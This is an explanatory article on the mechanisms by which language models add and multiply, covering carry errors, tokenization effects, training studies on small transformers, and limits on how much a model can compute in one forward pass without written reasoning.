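Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a collection of rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Their best argument is based on how the mechanism fails. If someone who adds by columns stopped carrying, they would get every sum with a carry wrong. But removing a whole type of rule from Llama3-8B lowered accuracy by only 29 points, even on the problems that the rule covers. The neurons that follow a rule also miss some cases, and the model makes mistakes on small sums that a working algorithm would never make. The researchers accept that models use waves, but regard them as one part of the larger collection.

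Overlap and error are poor grounds for ruling out an algorithm, though. Training doesn't push a network to use as few parts as possible, and extra parts protect the answer against noise. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, silencing just two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, moved some probability from the right answer to its neighbours. The other groups of neurons still indicated roughly the right answer. On Nikankin and colleagues' test, this would look like the loss of one heuristic among many, even though the two neurons have a specific role in a working algorithm.

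Sorting the neurons can't settle the matter either. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 5 fires most for results with a particular remainder when divided by 5, so it would count as a remainder rule. One that follows a long wave would often count as a range rule. Both accounts predict the 91 per cent figure. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories themselves, by looking for patterns a person can recognise, and that the model's own units may be different. The wave description has a similar weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a single neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, yet it still lost about a quarter of the performance.

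Experiments that change an intermediate value are better evidence, because researchers can predict the specific new answer and check it. Examples are the change from 1995 to 1998 and the 14 that came out of the August question. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, did the same with individual digits. They looked for neurons in Llama3-8B whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then copied those neurons' activity from one sum to another. For 347 + 231 = 578, copying the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit and give 573. In these tests, the model's answer changed to the predicted number 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds.

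The separation of digits is surprising in Llama3-8B because 347 enters the model as a single token. But the separation is only partial. In the larger Llama3-70B, the same swaps succeeded between 15 and 34 per cent of the time. The groups of neurons are also large, averaging about 60 per cent of a layer, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits. They found that the units group contained a neuron for even results and the hundreds group contained one for results from 900 to 999, which is where a digit-by-digit method would use them. They describe this comparison as small and preliminary. If they are right, the heuristics are less independent of one another than the word "bag" implies.

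An unfamiliar algorithm, carried out imprecisely, fits the evidence on adding two small numbers better than no algorithm at all. The parts form a method that would be exact without noise. The same parts work in citations, calendars and code, and changing one part changes the answer as arithmetic predicts. The evidence for an algorithm is much weaker for other operations. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of GPT-J's behaviour than a general-purpose summary of the same size. Of these accounts, only the bag of heuristics covers multiplication and division in any detail.

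Most of this evidence also comes from models that treat a whole number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads and writes single digits might work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits. Baeumel and colleagues tested one such model, Gemma 2 9B, which writes 578 as a 5, a 7 and an 8. While it was choosing the 5, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds column, a smaller and shorter-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. At that point, the other digits mattered only for whether the tens would carry into the hundreds. The digit circuits in Llama3-8B don't seem to handle carries. When the copied units digits should have carried a 1 into the tens, the model usually changed the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged.

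## Why long sums and products go wrong

Llama3-8B can write the answer to 226 − 68 as a single token. A longer answer takes several tokens, and a model that writes numbers in the usual order has to start with the leftmost digits. Column addition starts from the right, because the sum in each column includes the carry from the column to its right. Multiplication is harder, since a digit in the middle of the answer can depend on most of the digits in the question.

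### How a number becomes tokens

Developers split numbers into tokens in two main ways. Google's PaLM, the first Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models treat every digit as a separate token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

With three-digit tokens, digits from the same column can end up in different positions within their tokens. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 567 stays whole. To add them, the model has to match the lone 4 with the third digit of 567. Commas in long numbers group the digits from the right, which lines the columns up again. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that adding commas made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better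 at arithmetic. Commas still help some newer models, but *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted numbers. That model appears to read digits one at a time, so commas have no grouping to correct.

The grouping also affects the mistakes that larger models make. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Many wrong answers began with the same digits as the sum you get by shifting one of the numbers sideways. For example, in 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which treat each digit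 as a separate token, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, starting from the left, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Tokens can't be the only cause of these shifts, though, because the models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall.

Tokens also determine how much of an answer the model must work out in one forward pass. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one prediction, and its training gives no partial credit for 577. A model with single-digit tokens makes three predictions, each with its own loss, so training can correct one digit without disturbing the others.

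Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effect of reading numbers from the effect of writing them. They trained four versions of a small transformer on three-digit addition. Two versions wrote the answer as a whole number, in one token, and two wrote it digit by digit. In each pair, one version read the question as whole numbers and the other as digits. Both versions that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while both that wrote whole numbers learned erratically. Reading digits also helped when the answer was written as a whole number. In the best runs, the version that read digits reached 98.9 per cent accuracy, compared with only 85.3 per cent for the version that read whole numbers.

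When the models reached the equals sign, probes could read all three digits of the answer in the versions that wrote whole numbers at once, but only the first digit to be written in the versions that wrote one digit at a time. The models seem to compute little more than the next token requires. In this experiment the first digit was the units digit, because Baeumel and colleagues had reversed the numbers so that no carry had to be known in advance. Ordinary text puts the highest digit first, so a model has to account for any carries before it writes that digit.

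### A carry that starts in the last column

The sum of 347 and 653 is 1000. A model that writes the answer one digit at a time must first determine whether it begins with 1 or 9. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so the answer begins with 1 only if a carry arrives from the tens. The tens digits, 4 and 5, also add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The units digits, 7 and 3, add up to 10 and start a carry that passes through both columns. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

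Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models check only one column ahead. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column, and let $m$ be the largest carry that could reach that column. Under this rule, the model compares

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+m}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model picks one at random. When adding two numbers, $m$ is 1, and the results differ only if $t$ is 9. That is the case for the hundreds column of 347 + 653, so a model following this rule would begin the answer with 9 half the time. Having written the 9, it couldn't go back.

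The researchers tested the rule on sets of 100 three-digit additions, using three models that write numbers one digit at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers with the right hundreds digit.

| Example | Tens column | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 231 + 124 | Below 9 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 236 + 125 | Below 9, with a carry from the units | 100 | 96 | 99 |
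| 252 + 163 | 10 or more | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 246 + 155 | 9, with a carry from the units | 77 | 68 | 94 |
| 256 + 142 | 9, with no carry from the units | 71 | 75 | 80 |

Almost all the errors are in the last two rows, as the rule predicts, but the models made far fewer errors there than it predicts. The two rows require opposite decisions and differ only in the units column, so a model that didn't use the units would average about 50 per cent across them. Gemma-2-9B averaged 87 per cent. These models must be getting some information from the units column, though not enough to be reliable.

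An experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that the next column has a special role. The researchers copied the activity of the model's tens neurons from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. The probability of the correct hundreds digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

With more numbers to add, carries get larger and more columns become ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units column can carry up to 3, so the total could be anywhere from 28 to 31, and the carry could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues calculated how often the rule would give the right first digit by treating every possible column sum as equally likely, but some sums are more common than others. If the digits are random, the last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. When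 adding $k$ numbers, for $k$ up to ten, $k-1$ of those last digits are ambiguous, which gives an accuracy of $1 - (k-1)/20$.

| Numbers added | Largest carry | Accuracy if all column sums are equally likely | Accuracy with random digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 7 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly in line with the original predictions, and was lower still with eight or more numbers. The researchers call the predictions an upper bound, but Gemma-2-9B exceeded both predicted figures when adding two numbers, getting 98.8 per cent of first digits right. One-digit lookahead is therefore too strict a limit on what these models can do, although it describes well where they fail.

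Longer tokens shift the problem to longer numbers. Llama-3-8B got at least 99 per cent of the sums in every row of the first table right, because it writes a three-digit answer as one token. A six-digit answer takes two tokens, and the first can depend on a carry from the second. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds, where the digits add up to 9, and reaches the thousands. On sums of this kind, the much larger Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79 per cent when there were no carries.

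### Networks that learned to carry

A transformer can handle long carries even when it writes the largest digit first. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained 44 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most of the models that only added got more than 99.999 per cent of sums right with just two layers, writing the largest digit first.

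The researchers found the same method in all fifteen of the two-layer addition models they compared. Before writing any of the answer, the network sorts each column into one of three classes: a sum of 10 or more carries, a sum of 8 or less doesn't, and a sum of 9 carries only if the column to its right does. It then settles the uncertain columns, starting from the right. For 347 + 653, the units carry, which makes the tens and then the hundreds carry, so the answer begins with 1. The same pass provides the carry for each remaining digit. When the researchers replaced the outputs of individual components with averages, the resulting errors were those expected from each component's role in this method.

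An earlier network with one layer could pass a carry through two columns but not three or more. It got about 99 per cent of five-digit sums right but failed on cases such as 77778 + 22222. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a one-layer transformer. The model learned the units digit first, then single carries, and its loss stayed much noisier on consecutive carries. Each of its attention heads covered only about three neighbouring digits.

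Long carries are rare, which probably explains much of the difference between these networks and pretrained language models. If the digits are random, one column in ten adds up to 9, so only about one sum in a hundred has this in both the tens and hundreds columns, as 347 + 653 does. A model that handles single carries and guesses the rest will therefore predict most sums correctly, and the remaining errors add very little to its loss on ordinary text. Quirke and colleagues added rare cases to their training data and trained their networks only on arithmetic.

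### Slips near the boundary

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different account of carrying, in which the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. For any column, let $t_1$ be the digit sum one place to its right, $t_2$ the sum two places to its right, and so on. What they call the carry potential is

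$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

and the true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

A small error in the model's estimate of $\Phi$ makes no difference when $\Phi$ is 1.51, but can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1 when $\Phi$ is 0.98. Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, and that random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the pattern well. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34 per cent of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.98. It would be wrong half the time for the hundreds column of 347 + 653, where $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00, exactly on the boundary.

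This account explains the lookahead results better than a strict one-column limit does. Each column has a tenth of the weight of the column to its left, so the units have some influence on the hundreds, but noise easily hides that influence.

To test the idea, the researchers pushed the model's final internal state in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. A push of about 0.1 to 0.3 on their scale changed the digit for states near the boundary, while states further away needed about 0.5. They also rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry, which got 86.7 per cent of digits right. The carry was the main weakness, since supplying its true value raised accuracy to 96 per cent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

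Wen and colleagues argue that a model often has the right information when it writes the wrong digit. A cautious version of their method overrode the model only when its digit disagreed with both probes. It corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and introduced errors in about 2 per cent of the right ones. A less cautious version corrected 44 per cent of the wrong digits, so the probes could not recover the right digit for most of the errors. The researchers have not located the components that produce the estimate.

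Larger models make the same kind of error. Bie and colleagues counted "close carry errors", in which a model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together with shifted numbers, these account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were carry errors, while most of the other two models' were shifts.

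The carry errors looked largely random and independent of one another. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If a model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would get about a quarter of those sums wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall steadily with length even when a model uses the same procedure in every column, so falling accuracy is weaker evidence of heuristics than it first appears.

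### What a product requires

Long multiplication follows a short set of rules, which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write as follows. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. For each column $k$ of the answer, first add up the digit products that belong there:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

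Then add the carry from the column before, $r_{k-1}$, to get the column's total, $T_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$. The first column receives no carry. The total gives both the digit to write, $c_k$, and the carry to pass on, $r_k$:

$$c_k = T_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{T_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

"Mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. For 347 × 286:

| Column $k$ | Digit products | $s_k$ | Carry in | Total $T_k$ | Digit $c_k$ | Carry out |
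| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×6 | 64 | 8 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4×2 + 3×8 | 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 99242.

When you add two numbers, the carry is never more than 1. In this product of two three-digit numbers it reaches 8, and with four-digit factors it can reach 30. The units digit needs only one of the nine digit products. The hundreds digit needs six, three from its own column and three through the carry. The first digit depends on all nine, but a rough estimate of the product is often enough to get it right. The middle digits are the hardest because they need many exact products and an estimate doesn't help.

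### Training on four-digit products

Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but under 1 per cent of whole answers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. A twelve-layer network did no better.

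The order of writing can't explain this failure, because these networks wrote the units digit first, so each carry depended only on columns they had already dealt with.

A second network of the same size got every test problem right. At first, its training examples included written working, such as the partial products 48 and 360 and the running total 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. Yuntian Deng, a co-author, had earlier used this method to teach GPT-2 to multiply. Both networks learned by predicting the next token, so their results differed because of the text they had to predict.

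In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer picked one pair of digits to multiply and stored the result at that position in the text. Heads in the second layer collected these results when needed. For example, the network had already gathered two of the three pairs for the hundreds column of the answer while it was processing the hundreds digit of the second factor. Storing partial products at earlier positions lets a two-layer network do a calculation with many parts.

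Probes could also read the running total $T_k$ fairly accurately in the successful network, but not in the failed one. Bai and colleagues therefore returned to ordinary training without written working, but added a second penalty for errors in predicting the running total from two attention heads at each digit of the answer. In the 347 × 286 example, those totals are 42, 84, 72, 39 and 9. The small network then got 99 per cent of the products right. It had enough capacity for the procedure, but had not learned it when trained only to predict answers.

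Bai and colleagues blame the difficulty on long-range dependencies, meaning that each digit of the answer depends on distant parts of the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that the distance comes from writing the problem on a single line. Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them.

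Wei's result shows that multiplication doesn't inherently need long-range connections. But the grid contains all the digit products, and the training data showed the correct result of every step. The network also took more steps for longer numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. A language model given a multiplication problem on one line has none of these advantages, so long-range connections are still an obstacle for it.

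A simpler change to the text, putting a space between digits, can also make a large difference. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, with the most significant digit first and no written working. Without spaces, the network got 1 per cent of the answers right. With spaces, three runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. The researchers ran the version without spaces only once, but the gap is very wide.

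They suggest that a space between digits helps because it has no value to represent, so the network can use its internal state there for the calculation. Without the space, the state at each digit has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. The networks given spaces still learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

In these networks, the internal state at the space before a digit encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring, like a pointer on a dial. The researchers tested this by copying the state from one problem into another with a different carry and, in nearly every case, the same column sum. For one middle column of their best network, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 84 per cent of cases. Because the column sums matched, the test does not show whether the state holds the carry alone or the total of sum and carry. Either way,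 the network was using an intermediate value that ordinary long multiplication also needs. For some other columns, the carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit and moved to its own place in a later layer.

The remaining errors were almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, and so would a small error in the angle.

### Why wrong products look right

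Pretrained models make some stranger errors. *Close enough?* tested five small base models on 16,991 products, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by a mean of only 1.1 per cent of the true product. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7 per cent of those cases the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even. Picking a wrong digit at random would produce such a match about 44 per cent of the time, because only four of the nine wrong digits qualify.

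| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (odd or even) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The Llama and Gemma models didn't show the pattern. They were also much less accurate, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder problems. Llama still didn't show the pattern when the digits were spaced out so that it processed them one at a time. Accuracy alone can't explain the differences, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one but preserved parity less often. These are all small models, and the large models of 2026 multiply far more accurately.

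The carry account that fits addition failed on products of two-digit numbers, where Wen and colleagues' noise formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line did. The carry potential is much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99, and errors in the digit products can hide the effect of rounding. Carries still seem to matter near the front of the answer, where 64 per cent of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one.

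Models represent numbers with wave-like codes, and one of the waves separates odd from even, which may explain why parity survives. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a simple probe can read a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 from GPT-2's number tokens almost perfectly, but does no better than chance for 3, 7 or 9. This shows that parity is readily available to a model, but not why it survives when the rest of the digit is lost, or why only the Qwen models show the effect. Nobody has yet traced these errors inside the models.

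Errors like these are hard to notice. Suppose a model answers 347 × 286 with 99,262 instead of 99,242. The answer has the right length, first three digits and last digit, and is off by only 0.02 per cent. A reader might check it by rounding the question to 350 × 300 = 105,000, which is close enough to either number. Multiplying the last digits, 7 × 6 = 42, gives the expected final 2. These checks cover the size and the last digit, which are the easiest parts for the model to get right.

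Later digits can also make an early error in addition less obvious. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that when a model began its answer to 246 + 155, which is 401, with a 3, it tended to continue with 391 instead of 301, so the final answer was wrong by 10 instead of 100.

An old schoolroom check catches all of these near misses. It involves adding up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. For 347 × 286, the factors reduce to 5 and 7, and their product, 35, reduces to 8. The correct answer, 99,242, also reduces to 8, but 99,262 reduces to 1. The check works because it compares remainders after division by 9. Changing a single digit by anything from 1 to 8 always changes that remainder, and so does adding or dropping a carry of 1.

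## What current models can compute without writing steps

Small transformers trained from scratch rarely learn to multiply four-digit numbers unless someone changes the training text or the loss. Several large models from 2026 get nearly all such products right while writing only the answer. How far this can go depends partly on the network's number of layers, which is fixed and limits how many operations a forward pass can perform in sequence.

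### How many steps fit into one pass

To test models on sums with several steps, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, generated thousands of expressions like this one, where // means dividing and rounding down:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The expression has six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each step needs the previous result. You multiply −35 by 23 to get −805, divide by 30 to get −27 after rounding, multiply by −68 to get 1,836, subtract that from −65 to get −1,901, and subtract that from 133 to get 2,034. The sixth operation, 77 − (−56) = 133, can happen at any point before the final subtraction. Even if some operations are done in parallel, the calculation still takes five sequential steps.

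Thousands of neurons work at the same time in each layer of a transformer, but only later layers can use their output. Results from the last layer can return to the first only through a token that the model writes.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They broke each network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and counted the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because both pairs can go first, and adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$. For the 27-billion-parameter model reading $T$ tokens, the longest chain has at most

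$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

operations, or 11,662 at the maximum length. A longer prompt therefore gives the model a lot more parallel work but hardly any more depth. The number of useful steps is much smaller than 11,662, since each layer spends many operations just adding up weighted inputs. The limit also belongs to this design. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each token to the next, the longest chain grows in proportion to the length of the text.

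Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A threshold gate checks whether the number of 1s among its inputs reaches a fixed value, so a single gate can determine whether most of a thousand inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for every input length and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

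Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which fairly describes 16- or 32-bit numbers and inputs of thousands of tokens. The result applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

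Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to nested expressions and systems of linear equations, using arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. Both problems are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class in which circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then no fixed number of layers is enough to solve either problem directly unless the network's width grows faster than any power of the input length.

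This restriction is weaker than it may sound, because growth is logarithmic and doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of rounds. The rounds needed for an expression with seven operations could fit comfortably into a model with dozens of layers. The theorem also gives no length at which a particular model must fail.

### Why multiplication is not ruled out

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC⁰. People multiply by hand in a long sequence of steps, but very few of those steps depend on earlier ones. In 347 × 286, the nine products of single digits can be computed independently, and adding them up is mostly counting, which threshold gates do.

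Even the carries in addition don't have to be computed one after another, because every column can be checked at the same time to see whether a carry from further right would reach it.

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for transformers that write a product a few digits at a time, without writing intermediate steps. A fixed number of layers is enough for numbers of any length if the width grows with the square of the number of digits and the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If every internal number has only a few bits, the required width grows faster than any power of the length, because single neurons can't hold the intermediate totals. Consistent with this, lower precision did little harm to addition but a lot to multiplication in the paper's experiments, which included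 Llama-3.1-8B.

So when small networks fail at four-digit multiplication, the cause is what they learned. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

### Four-digit products, answered at once

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave thirteen large models the same 1,000 random products of two four-digit numbers, and 1,000 nested expressions of the kind Greenblatt had used. They told the models to reply immediately with just the number, and each prompt included ten examples that showed only questions and answers. These are the percentages seven of the models got right.

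| Model | Four-digit products | Nested expressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 23.2 |

All the models except GPT-5.5 did worse on the nested expressions, even though those involve smaller numbers. This would be expected if depth is the main limit, but it isn't proof, because web text probably contains far more plain products than nested expressions with remainders and rounded division.

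A model that answers immediately can still use several forward passes, because it runs one for each token of the answer. An eight-digit product takes eight passes if the model writes one digit at a time, and about three if it writes three at a time. But the model can write only the answer during those passes, so it cannot write down partial products.

To keep the models from writing out their reasoning, the researchers switched off each model's reasoning setting and, where they could, began the reply with "Answer:", so that a number had to come next. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and one other model don't allow the reply to be started this way, so for those three the researchers could only discard replies that contained working. Models tend to write working when a problem is hard, so the remaining problems are easier than average.

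When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a count before answering nested expressions, 61 per cent of its replies contained working, and it got 67 per cent of the rest right. When they blocked the working, it got about 58 per cent right, which suggests that the earlier figure was too high. GPT-5.5's scores may be too high for the same reason.

The cleanest evidence comes from Qwen3.5-397B. Its weights are public, so the researchers could run it on their own machines, where no outside service could add hidden reasoning or a calculator. It got 90.6 per cent of the products right there, compared with 99.3 per cent through a commercial provider. The way a model is set up evidently affects its score, and Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking.

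The same model scored zero when the prompt had no solved examples. Ten answers without working can't teach multiplication, so the examples must have prompted the model to use a procedure it already had. Someone who tested it only without examples would have concluded that it couldn't multiply.

### Competition problems and chains of facts

Greenblatt also collected 907 competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. In one, the solver must count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5 solved this without writing any steps, but gave the wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

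Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent of the problems right overall when it had to answer at once, and about 91 per cent when it could reason in writing. Gemini 3 Pro got 47 per cent when answering at once, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 17 per cent.

Contest problems circulate online with their solutions, so models may have memorised some of them. Greenblatt rejected several better-known collections for this reason. Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent of those problems right without writing steps, and its success did not depend on their difficulty. On the new collection, its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder, as expected if the model is solving them. Greenblatt still thinks it plausible that some memorised problems affected the results.

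Adding text that gave no new information improved accuracy. When the prompt ended with a count from 1 to 300, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. On nested expressions, ten copies of the problem raised accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent. One reader suggested that the longer prompt might have helped only by signalling that accuracy mattered. Greenblatt tested this with a prompt that announced the extra text but didn't include it, and accuracy stayed at 46 per cent.

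Extra tokens let a transformer compute at more positions in parallel. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, given enough extra tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit in TC⁰ by using the added positions as gates. The tokens don't add layers, so they can't remove the limit on sequential steps.

That limit seems to show up when models have to chain facts together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions right and 34 per cent of the three-step ones, but did little better than chance with four steps. Accuracy fell much faster than it would have if every step had the same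 independent chance of success. In that case, 60 per cent for two steps would imply about 46 per cent for three and 36 per cent for four.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for it and counted as wrong any response that still contained reasoning. There is a small chance that the provider ran some reasoning without reporting it, which would make these figures too high.

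Models can sometimes complete four steps without writing them out. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts, repeated along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and more than 75 per cent of four-step ones. Matching an entry in a table is a simple operation for attention heads, while recalling a fact from the weights takes both early and late layers. A chain of three or four recalls may therefore use up layers that a chain of matches would leave free.

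Facts that don't depend on one another are much easier to combine. When asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168), both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel. When given the harder task of naming the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead), Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro was right 20 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent with a count added to the prompt.

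### Minutes of human work

Accuracy on one set of problems depends on how hard the set happens to be. To compare models over several years, researchers instead estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fit a curve to the model's success rate $p$ on tasks that take people a time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

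The horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the success rate is one half, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon for maths problems answered immediately at 3.5 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon doubled every nine months. Instead of timing people, he had Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high-school contest.

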